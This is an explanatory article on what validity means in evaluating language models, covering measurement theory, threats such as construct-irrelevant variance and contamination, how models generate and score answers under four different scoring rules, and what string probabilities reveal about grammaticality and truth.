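# What Validity Means When Evaluating Language Models

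## What validity means in measurement, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People evaluate one much as a school examines pupils, by giving it a set of questions, marking the responses and drawing a conclusion from the total. Validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support that conclusion. For example, if a model gets 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right, that score alone is not enough to show that it can reason mathematically or help a child with homework. Researchers who build tests for language models took the concept from psychology and education, where testers have argued over it for about a century.

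Evaluations of language models also use different standards of correctness. Some use the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and some test whether its answers stay correct when the questions change. Others grade the reasoning the model writes out, or use human or automated ratings of the answer's quality. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a finding that it is "correct" can support quite different conclusions depending on the standard used.

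### Scores, constructs and reliability

A construct is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or reasoning ability. A score is the number that a scoring rule produces from the responses. Reliability is the consistency of a test taker's scores across repeated sittings or different versions of the test.

A careless author might write a multiple-choice geography quiz in which the correct option is nearly always the longest. A program that picks the longest option scores 95 out of 100 each time it takes the quiz, and close to 95 on the same author's next quiz. Its scores are highly reliable, but they are no evidence that the program knows geography.

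The program's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, is 95 per cent. Validity concerns what anyone may conclude from its responses. Its score supports some conclusions, such as that the program will do well on this author's next quiz, but not others. Logical validity is a different concept. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, so "all fish can fly, a trout is a fish, therefore a trout can fly" is valid even though its conclusion is false. Researchers test whether language models can recognise logical validity, and such a test can itself have good or poor validity in the measurement sense.

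Reliability and validity have a mathematical link, though a one-sided one. In classical test theory, the standard older model of test scores, an observed score X is the sum of a stable part T and random error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the error is unrelated to some outside measure Y, then

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

and a test with a reliability of 0.64 cannot correlate with anything above 0.8. Low reliability therefore puts a ceiling on how well a test can predict. High reliability guarantees nothing, since corr(T, Y) may be zero, as it presumably is for the longest-option program and knowledge of geography.

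### Is it the test that is valid, or the conclusion?

According to Hathcoat's *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (2013), test developers before the 1940s mostly wanted to predict later performance, and they generally considered a test valid for anything it predicted. This approach leaves the measure of later performance unexamined. If a firm checks its aptitude test against managers' ratings, it also needs to know whether the ratings are any good, and checking them requires another measure. Theorists moved away from prediction partly for this reason, and their successors still disagree over what sort of thing can be valid.

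*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) treats validity as a property of the test itself. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature is real and differences in it move the mercury.

Borsboom argues for the definition in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Scientists measure length, blood pressure and intelligence by very different methods, but he finds that they always assume some attribute helps cause the outcome. He also separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. This account departs from the textbooks in several ways. Validity has no degrees, and the square root of the reliability is an upper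 limit on a correlation, which is not the same thing as validity. A test can also be valid when nobody has any evidence for it, as Hathcoat points out, or invalid when the evidence looks strong.

Borsboom and his co-authors treat correlations between tests as weak evidence of validity. They want a theory of how the attribute produces the response. Their example is a task in which children predict which way a loaded balance will tip. Developmental psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different stages, so a tester can write items that a child using a given strategy should get wrong, then check whether children fall into groups with those patterns of errors. The causal claim is that differences between people in an attribute such as extraversion produce differences in their answers. It does not require that anything called "extraversion" operate inside one person.

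In the rival account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted. Michael Kane of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, set out this account in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 2013. A tester first writes down every inference that leads from the responses to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each, and then examines whether this argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 test items on statistical hypothesis testing. Comparing the items with a course's objectives may be enough to conclude that students have learned what the course taught, but concluding from the same items that they have an aptitude for statistics takes much stronger evidence.

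Kane's account of validity also covers the uses of a score. Bad consequences can make a use unacceptable, but they need not invalidate the interpretation it relies on, and a sound interpretation does not by itself justify a use. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that one word now covers two incompatible things, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Borsboom goes further, arguing that a concept that includes every question anyone can raise about a test is too broad to be workable.

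The two accounts differ mainly on whether the attribute has to exist. Kane takes no position on whether it does. A college can doubt that "critical thinking" is a real attribute and still have good grounds for using a test of it to predict grades. Borsboom does not see how one can ask whether a test measures an attribute if the attribute doesn't exist.

The causal definition is hard to apply to language models. There is no agreed theory of what reasoning ability would be in such a program, or of how more of it would lead to more right answers, so an evaluator could rarely show that the two conditions hold. The definition is also more lenient than it looks. If some of fifty programs know geography and the others pick the longest option, differences in knowledge do cause some of the differences in scores, so the careless quiz arguably counts as valid. The effect of option length then belongs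 to a separate question, which is how well the quiz measures knowledge. Evaluators most need to know this, and it is a matter of degree.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two accounts as complementary and build on the argument-based one. The causal account describes what must be true of the world for a measurement to succeed, while the argument-based account describes how to justify a conclusion from the measurement. Their choice seems to lose nothing, because the causal claim can still appear as one interpretation among others, though a demanding one.

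### Two threats, and two kinds of evidence

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argued for a single concept of validity in place of the older separate types. Its names for the two ways a test can miss its construct have become standard. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, such as the length of the options in the geography quiz. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. A geography quiz that covered only capital cities would have this problem even if its options were carefully written.

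Both occur in benchmarks, the standard sets of items with fixed scoring rules that developers use to compare models. One example is Task 15 of bAbI, a benchmark of simple reasoning exercises. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a factor analysis of the results, a method that finds groups of items which the same models tend to get right or wrong together. One group consisted of all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 items whose answer was "wolf". The animal in the answer should make no difference if only deduction matters, so part of the difference between models seems to come from which animal a model tends to name. The grouping does not show how large that part is, and deduction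 may still account for much of the total score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives AIME as an example of under-representation. AIME is a mathematics competition that bars calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Irrelevant factors can raise or lower a score, which makes them hard to spot. The habit of choosing the longest option raises it, while requiring answers in a strict computer-readable format lowers it for a model that can solve the problem but gets the format wrong.

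Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed using correlations to check whether scores reflect the construct being measured or the method used to measure it. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different constructs. Their matrix crosses at least two constructs with at least two methods. For example, an evaluator could test a group of models on arithmetic and history, each by multiple choice and by free response. The two arithmetic scores should correlate strongly. If the multiple-choice arithmetic score correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice history score than with the free-response arithmetic score, the format is probably driving the results.

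The item-level position paper includes a small exercise of this kind. It took four groups of items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and correlated models' scores on each group with their scores on GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). Scores on items that seemed to call for formal, quantitative reasoning correlated more strongly with both benchmarks than scores on items that seemed to call for recall or conceptual explanation. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5 proposed the labels for the four groups before the researchers revised them, and the paper treats the result as descriptive.

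### The chain from a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a procedure for benchmarks. They write the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M and additional assumptions A together imply the inference I. Strong enough assumptions can always make this step logically valid, but validity in the measurement sense depends on how well supported the assumptions are.

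They break the path from score to conclusion into smaller inferences and give sufficient conditions for each, though weaker conditions may sometimes be enough. GSM8K is a convenient example. Bean and colleagues describe it in three parts. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems with a short free response, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

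**Generalization** runs from the score on these particular items to the expected score on new items of the same kind. For a model f and n items, each with a question x and a right answer y, the observed or empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The expected error R(f) is the average of ℓ over the whole population from which the items came. The first can stand in for the second if the items are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. The last condition is easy to check. With 1,000 items and 90 per cent right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), just under one percentage point.

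Independence is harder to secure. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and if that text contains the GSM8K problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the score partly reflects memory. Even without contamination, researchers can weaken independence by using one benchmark for years and keeping the methods that happen to do well on it. A more modest conclusion may still hold when the original does not. For example, when researchers re-created the image benchmark ImageNet with new pictures, models scored lower but kept their ranking.

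**Extrapolation** extends the conclusion to other relevant benchmarks. Performance has to hold up on related problems and other distributions of data, and scores under one metric have to be informative about scores under others. For GSM8K, that means testing word problems by other authors, with different phrasing and less convenient numbers, and perhaps using a marking scheme that gives credit for intermediate steps. The evidence comes mainly from running these other tests.

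**Conceptualization** goes from a set of benchmarks to the task in the abstract, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The problems must capture what is essential to the task, the data must represent its range, and the metric must reflect success at it. More testing alone can't settle whether they do, because the answer depends on what one takes mathematical reasoning to be. Grade-school word problems, for example, contain no proofs, and exact match gives full marks to a correct number reached through two cancelling mistakes. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's view, attributing an underlying capability to the model also requires a theory of that capability and its relation to others, along with test items that sample the behaviour the theory links to it. They doubt that anyone yet has such a theory for language models.

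**Decision** is the step from performance to action. A school might adopt any model above 90 per cent as a homework tutor. The rule has to reflect the costs and benefits for the purpose in hand, treat relevant groups fairly, and avoid harmful effects on the wider system. A GSM8K score has little to offer on any of the three. It contains nothing about whether a child understands the explanation, whether the tutor works as well for children who are still learning English, or whether pupils stop practising once they have it. (Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss one more inference, predictability, for claims that no model could do much better than the best one so far.)

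Kane compares such inferences to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if any one span fails. For GSM8K, the early inferences are easier to test, but most of what people want to conclude depends on the later ones. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for assessing people, includes a step before generalization called scoring, which turns an observation into a mark. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's chain, the metric does this inside the benchmark. Scoring needs separate attention with a language model because several quite different things can serve as the observation. What they are depends on how the model works.

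### How an answer comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Unbelievable" might become three tokens, and a long number several. Given all the tokens so far, the model, a large neural network, computes a number z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

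p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or evaluator chooses. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If a model gives "forty" a probability of 0.5 after some question, and gives "-two" a probability of 0.9 after "forty", then "forty-two" has a probability of 0.45. Because no token's probability can exceed 1, long strings tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of their quality. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can compute this product for any string, including one the model would hardly ever produce.

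To produce text, the program picks one token, adds it to the sequence, computes new probabilities and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). This choice affects the score, so a score describes a model together with its settings. If there are only two possible answers, each a single token, and the right one has a probability of 0.8, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the right answer in 80 per cent of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 94 per cent, and greedy decoding gives the right answer every time. If the wrong answer were the more probable one, greedy decoding would be perfectly reliable but always wrong.

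The probabilities come from training, which usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers take a vast body of text and adjust the network's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the text. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(next token). This value is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01, so tokens the network rated improbable raise the average most. The calculation is the same whether the text is accurate or mistaken.

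Post-training turns the result into something that answers questions. Developers commonly begin by training on examples of good answers, in the same next-token way. They then often collect ratings: people, or other models, compare two answers A and B to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number r such that

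P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

They then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make high-reward answers more probable, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. This strengthens whatever qualities the raters tended to prefer, which usually include correctness and may include tone or length.

Reward can also come from a short program instead of a rater when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming task has tests that the code must pass. In the simplest form, the program checks only the final result, not the steps before it. Both kinds of reward change the token probabilities. After pretraining, these probabilities can be read as estimates of how a text would continue, but that interpretation is no longer quite accurate after post-training, because they also reflect what earned reward.

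Many current models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Developers can ask for it in the prompt, and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards tends to encourage it. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives it more computation to work with, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then a sum over all the chains c that the model might have written:

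P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

A single run shows only one of those chains. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's chains reach 42 and the other 30 per cent contain a slip and reach 36. Once a chain is complete, the model may assign a probability of 0.99 to whichever result the chain reached. The final token's probability would then be close to 1 in any single run, even though the model would get the question wrong in about 30 of every 100 runs.

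## One answer under four scoring rules

An evaluator can write each of the four standards of correctness as an exact scoring rule. Which of two models scores higher can depend on the rule, even on a primary-school sum.

Suppose a school needs 40 pens, and the shop sells them in packs of 6. Six packs hold only 36 pens, so the school has to buy 7 packs. Two models, A and B, both write "7".

When Model A has to answer immediately after the question, it gives "7" a probability of 0.60 and "6" a probability of 0.30. Its written solution has three steps, the second of which is false: the school needs 40 ÷ 6 packs, 40 ÷ 6 = 7, so it should buy 7. Model A solves 6 of 10 altered versions of the problem. Of 100 raters who see both models' solutions, 70 prefer Model A's.

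When Model B answers straight after the question, it gives "6" a probability of 0.48 and "7" a probability of 0.45. When it can write out its working, it writes that 40 ÷ 6 is about 6.67 and that 6 packs would leave the school 4 pens short, then answers 7. It solves 9 of the 10 altered versions. B's two answers differ because its written steps change the probabilities of what follows.

### Rule 1: the most probable option

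Let x be the question, y the reference answer (the one the evaluator counts as right) and a any of the answer options. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out the usual calculation. It starts from the log of the option's string probability, which is a sum over the option's tokens:

ℓ(a) = Σ log P(tokenⱼ | x, token₁, …, tokenⱼ₋₁)

Because the sum tends to favour short options, a common remedy is to divide it by |a|, the number of characters in the option:

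s(a) = ℓ(a) / |a|

S₁ = 1 if s(y) is the highest of all the options, and 0 otherwise

For example, a 4-character option with ℓ = −3 beats a 20-character option with ℓ = −8 on the raw sum. Dividing by the number of characters changes the scores to −0.75 and −0.40, so the longer option wins. In the pens problem each option is a single digit, so this adjustment makes no difference. A scores 1 and B scores 0.

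Another adjustment would change B's mark. Some options are probable whatever the question, and an evaluator can correct for this by subtracting log P(a), the option's log probability without the question. Suppose B gives "6" a probability of 0.10 and "7" a probability of 0.08 without the question. The adjusted scores are then ln(0.48/0.10) ≈ 1.57 for "6" and ln(0.45/0.08) ≈ 1.73 for "7". Since "7" now scores higher, B is marked right.

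There is no single correct adjustment. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, specifies a scoring rule for each dataset after comparing the results of different rules. It subtracts the answer's log probability without the question on some datasets, divides by the number of characters on others, and uses the unadjusted sum on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. For some models, dividing by characters gives slightly better results on BoolQ, but only because "yes" is one character longer than "no".

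Such details can decide which model looks best. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. They scored the models under two setups, both of which read the answers from option probabilities. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. With no ties, this means the two setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The setups also differed in several other ways, including how they presented the options and averaged the tasks, so the length adjustment may not be the main cause.

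This rule suits a developer who wants to know whether a half-trained model has begun to favour right answers over wrong ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that it is more common in pretraining, when models lack the question-and-answer format needed to mark their text. The rule ignores what the model would write if it could work through the problem. It also ignores how close the probabilities were, so B's 0.45 against 0.48 counts the same as 0.01 against 0.98. It can also miss probability that went to another wording of the right answer, such as "seven", a problem called surface form competition.

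### Rule 2: the share of altered versions

A teacher who plans to change the numbers in the problem needs to know whether the model will still get it right. For this the evaluator writes K versions of the item, x₁ to x_K, each with its own reference answer, and calculates

S₂ = (1/K) Σ 1[f(xₖ) = yₖ]

where f(xₖ) is the model's final answer and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9. The choice of versions matters. If the school needs 42 pens, exactly 7 packs will do, and a model that has merely picked up the habit of dividing and adding one will answer 8.

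*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) applies this rule to competition mathematics by replacing the constants in each problem with variables and generating up to five versions. It calls the average above the "loose" score and recommends a "strict" one, which multiplies the marks instead of averaging them, so a model gets credit only if it solves every version. Under the strict rule, A and B would both score 0 on the pens problem.

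The strict score also depends on how many versions the evaluator writes. If B had a 0.9 chance of solving each version, independently of the others, it would solve all five with a probability of about 0.59. A, with a 0.6 chance on each, would do so with a probability of about 0.08. On one set of problems in Yao and colleagues' study, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 72.0 per cent on the loose measure and 57.0 on the strict one, while Light-R1-7B-DS scored 75.8 and 54.9. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, though neither gap is large compared with the spread the study reports.

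An average also doesn't show which versions the model gets wrong. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of having models solve school mathematics problems, using both the original problems and copies with new names and numbers. It sorted problems by how their marks changed between the original and the copy, because a method that loses marks on many problems and gains them on many others can show the same net drop as one whose marks barely change. If A's four failures were all versions where the division comes out exactly, we would learn more about A from that pattern than from its average of 0.6.

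### Rule 3: the right answer with the right steps

Now let v₁ to vₘ be marks for the m steps the model writes, each 1 if the step is correct and supported and 0 if not. Then

S₃ = 1[f(x) = y] × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

and one bad step is enough for a score of 0. A scores 0 and B scores 1. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) contains nearly the same rule as an instruction to a model acting as grader, which must mark the reasoning as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is correct.

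Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, report two error rates that together give the average of S₃. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error rate is the share with at least one wrong step among the problems whose final answer is right. The share of problems that pass the combined rule is therefore

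(1 − final-answer error) × (1 − trace error)

Their best system had error rates of 12.7 and 3.4 per cent, so it would pass on about 84 per cent of problems. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 150 mathematics problems. The best scores were 5.8 out of 10 for final answers alone and 5.14 on a measure that also counts the reasoning.

Marking steps takes more judgement than marking answers. A sympathetic reader might take A's "40 ÷ 6 = 7" as shorthand for rounding up. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for steps that express incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution, and A's step is wrong because it expresses incorrect information. Annotators still disagreed. One system had a trace error rate of 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was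 enough. Its final-answer error was 23.5 per cent, so its pass rate under this rule could be anywhere from about 52 to 70 per cent.

Whether wrong steps matter depends on the user. Someone buying pens can check the 7 and ignore the working, but a pupil who copies A's solution learns something false. Uesato and colleagues cite education as a case where the steps matter. They point out that wrong answers are easy to filter out, but wrong steps that lead to a right answer are much harder to catch.

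A score of 0 does not show what went wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite failure to A's, in which a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then chose the option for Africa. It would also score 0. A pass does not show that B's steps produced its answer, which B might have remembered. A stricter variant multiplies S₃ by a mark for faithfulness, which is 1 only if the written steps reflect what determined the answer. To assign this mark, an evaluator generally has to do more than read the text.

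### Rule 4: the preferred answer

The last rule compares two answers to the same question. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

S₄ = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Developers use this formula to fit reward models, with r as the reward score. In Lambert's derivation, each answer has a positive strength p, and a rater picks the first answer with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each p as eʳ gives the formula above.

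Since 70 of 100 raters chose A's solution, the strengths are in the ratio 7 to 3 and

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A scores 0.70 against B, and B scores 0.30 against A. The estimate is rough because there are only 100 raters. The 95 per cent interval for the share of raters who prefer A is about 61 to 79 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4 to 1.3.

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same result as scores of −9.15 and −10, so S₄ can be high even when both answers are wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often just the better of those on offer. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough to predict raters' preferences. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.85 and B's exceeds that of some model C by 0.85, the formula implies that A beats C about 84 per cent of the time, but real raters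 may not follow this pattern.

This score is useful to a company deciding which of two assistants its customers would rather use. For some requests, it may be the only one of the four available. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no answer key and can be judged by little besides people's preferences. The pens problem does have a right answer, and the 70 raters may have missed the false step or liked A's brevity or tone more than they minded the mistake.

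### Choosing and combining the rules

These are the results for the two invented models:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Most probable option, divided by length | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2. Share of altered versions solved | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| 3. Right answer with right steps | 0 | 1 | B |
| 4. Preferred answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |

The division into four is one way to organize the subject. Evaluators can also combine the rules, for instance by requiring correct steps on every altered version. But a combination needs weights, and the choice of weights can change the outcome. A simple average of the four scores gives A 0.575 and B 0.55, so A wins. Counting the score for written steps twice would put B ahead.

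Zheng and colleagues use a weighted score of this kind, with 70 per cent for the reasoning and 30 per cent for the final answer. If a grader accepts two of A's three steps, A gets 6.7 out of 10 for reasoning and 10 for the answer, or about 7.7 overall, whereas the same text scores 0 when every step must be right. Their full method then deducts points, for example for mistakes early in the solution.

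The first three rules also rely on a reference answer that somebody chose. The answer to "How many packs must the school buy?" is 7, while the answer to "How many packs can you fill with 40 pens?" is 6. If the author mixed up the two questions and put 6 in the key, B would pass the probability rule, A would fail it, and both would fail on the written answer.

Test builders work hard to avoid this. Yao and colleagues derived and checked their answers by hand. Zheng and colleagues had people independently solve each problem again, and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. Uesato and colleagues dropped problems that their annotators flagged as ambiguous. Some mislabelled items get through anyway, and a model can lose marks on them for correct answers. These errors matter more as models improve. Lambert observes that when scores on a benchmark approach 100 per cent, the items models still miss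 are the hard ones and, in many cases, the mislabelled ones.

Preference scores need no answer key, but someone still has to choose the raters and the answer to compare against. A's score of 0.70 came from 100 people comparing it with B, and a group of 100 mathematics teachers might well have preferred B.

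## What a string's probability shows about grammar and truth

A language model assigns a probability to any string, so a score built on string probability needs no raters and sometimes no answer key. Researchers use such scores to study whether models have learned the grammar of a language and whether what they write is likely to be true. Both uses are difficult because a string's probability depends on its length, its topic and how often people write similar things, as well as on its grammar and truth.

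### Four properties that come apart

A string is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, plausible if someone who didn't know the facts could readily believe it, and true if what it states is the case. It is probable if a model gives it a high probability, which is a matter of degree and varies between models. A string can have any one of these properties without the other three:

| String | Probable | Grammatical | Plausible | True |
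|---|---|---|---|---|
| of the | yes | no | no claim | no claim |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | no | yes | no | no |
| Cordelia have bought a ladder on Tuesday (she bought nothing) | no | no | yes | no |
| Venus take longer to turn once than to circle the Sun | no | no | no | yes |

"Of the" is more probable than almost any complete sentence because it is short and both words are common. The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence about green ideas in 1957 to show that people recognise a string as grammatical even when nobody would expect to see it. The sentence has since become famous, so a model may now give it a fairly high probability. The last two rows depend on reading a faulty string as the sentence its writer evidently meant. Someone who thinks an ungrammatical string states nothing would say that only grammatical strings can be plausible or true.

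### Why a good sentence can score below a bad one

A string's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. None of these is above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. Suppose a grammatical sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. Its log probability is 20 × ln 0.2 ≈ −32. An ungrammatical string of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, has a log probability of 4 × ln 0.01 ≈ −18. The ungrammatical string is nearly a million times as probable as the sentence, even though each of its tokens is less probable than any token in the sentence.

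Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that no probability cut-off can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. If an ungrammatical string has probability p, at most 1/p strings can be at least as probable, since the probabilities of all complete strings add up to 1. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical strings must be less probable than the ungrammatical one.

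Dividing by the number of tokens would put the two invented strings in the right order, but it doesn't correct for differences in content. A model may still give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

The usual remedy is the minimal pair, two strings that are as close in meaning as possible and differ by a single error, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The model passes if it gives the grammatical string the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has about 67,000 such pairs in 67 sets, each built around one kind of error.

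Researchers had used minimal pairs for years with little more than an informal justification. Hu and colleagues supply a formal one by modelling how written text comes about. A writer first picks a message m, then either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or slips (g = 0). The probability of a string is a sum over all the messages and both outcomes:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so that each message has exactly one grammatical string. They also assume that slips are rare and usually produce a string close to the intended one.

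For a grammatical string s, nearly all the probability then comes from writers who meant m and got it right, so P(s) ≈ P(m). For its ungrammatical partner s′, it comes from writers who meant m or something close to it and slipped, so P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m). Here ε is the chance of a slip and A reflects how likely a slip is to produce this particular string. Subtracting the logs gives

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log(ε × A)

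and the probability of the message has cancelled. If writers slip once in 100 sentences and one slip in ten takes this form, the correct string should be about 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether the sentence is about rain or about purple giraffes.

A small example shows what happens without the pairing. Choosing between "the" and "a", "moon" and "moons", and "emerge" and "emerges" gives eight strings, three of them grammatical. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People mostly write about one moon, so the string with the more common message gets the higher probability despite its error.

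### Three predictions about sentence pairs

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

They predict that the two log probabilities in a minimal pair will rise and fall together, since both contain log P(m), and that this correlation will weaken as the pairs become less well matched in meaning. The results largely agree, but they are fairly weak evidence about grammar. The two strings in a pair share nearly all their words, so even a model that only counted word frequencies would give them similar scores.

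The next prediction is that, if matching cancels the message, the difference between human ratings of two paired sentences will correlate with the difference between their log probabilities. Native speakers had rated the sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale, and the correlation appeared in both languages. It weakened for poorly matched pairs in English, as predicted, but not clearly in Chinese, where there were only 213 pairs. This result would be harder to produce with a word-counting model, because the difference in log probability has to track how bad the error sounds to people.

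Finally, they predict that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when the sentences are pooled instead of compared in matched pairs. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so random guessing would give 0.5. None of the five scores they tried, including the average per token and one that corrects for word frequency, got above 0.75. The same models picked the grammatical sentence in about 80 per cent of matched pairs.

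Critics have used the poor separation between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as evidence against the models. Evelina Leivada and her co-authors argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system being tested, and that we shouldn't judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. They also say that asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor substitute for comparing probabilities, because answering takes skills besides grammar.

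The reply rebuts the claim that overlapping probabilities prove ignorance of grammar, but it doesn't show that a model can do what people do. Passing minimal pairs on verb agreement is evidence that the model's probabilities are sensitive to verb agreement, but only to the extent that the sentences in each pair match in meaning. It doesn't support using the probabilities to mark single sentences right or wrong.

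### Looking for grammar inside the network

A model might still represent grammaticality internally even if its output probabilities mix grammar with other factors. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such representations in 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that works on a network's internal numbers. For each sentence, they took the vector, or list of numbers, that the network's last hidden layer holds at the final punctuation mark. They averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences, did the same for the ungrammatical ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector points along that direction rather than against it, so it doesn't need a second sentence for comparison.

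Li and Kim fitted a probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. They counted a set as a success if the probe beat one fitted on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13 per cent of the sets for the smallest model and 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B, one of the largest.

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probe could have been detecting probability instead of grammaticality. To check, Li and Kim deliberately reversed the usual pattern, fitting new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability should then have misclassified many ordinary sentences, but accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points for any model.

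Plausibility made little difference either. Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost about one point on average when tested on nonsensical ones. But some overlap with general acceptability remained. Probes fitted on one kind of grammatical error worked on 56 per cent of other grammar sets, but also on 11 per cent of sets about other properties, such as whether an event could happen.

These are good controls, and they count against the view that a system trained on likelihood can represent only likelihood. But the signal is faint. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified about 67 per cent of English sentences correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A successful probe also shows only that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it to produce text.

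### From grammar to truth

Minimal pairs do not test truth the way they test grammar. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, but both are grammatical and they express different messages, m₁ and m₂. In Hu and colleagues' model, the gap between their log probabilities is log P(m₁) − log P(m₂), which depends on how often people express each message. The true sentence is therefore more probable on subjects where people mostly write true things, but less probable where a mistake is popular.

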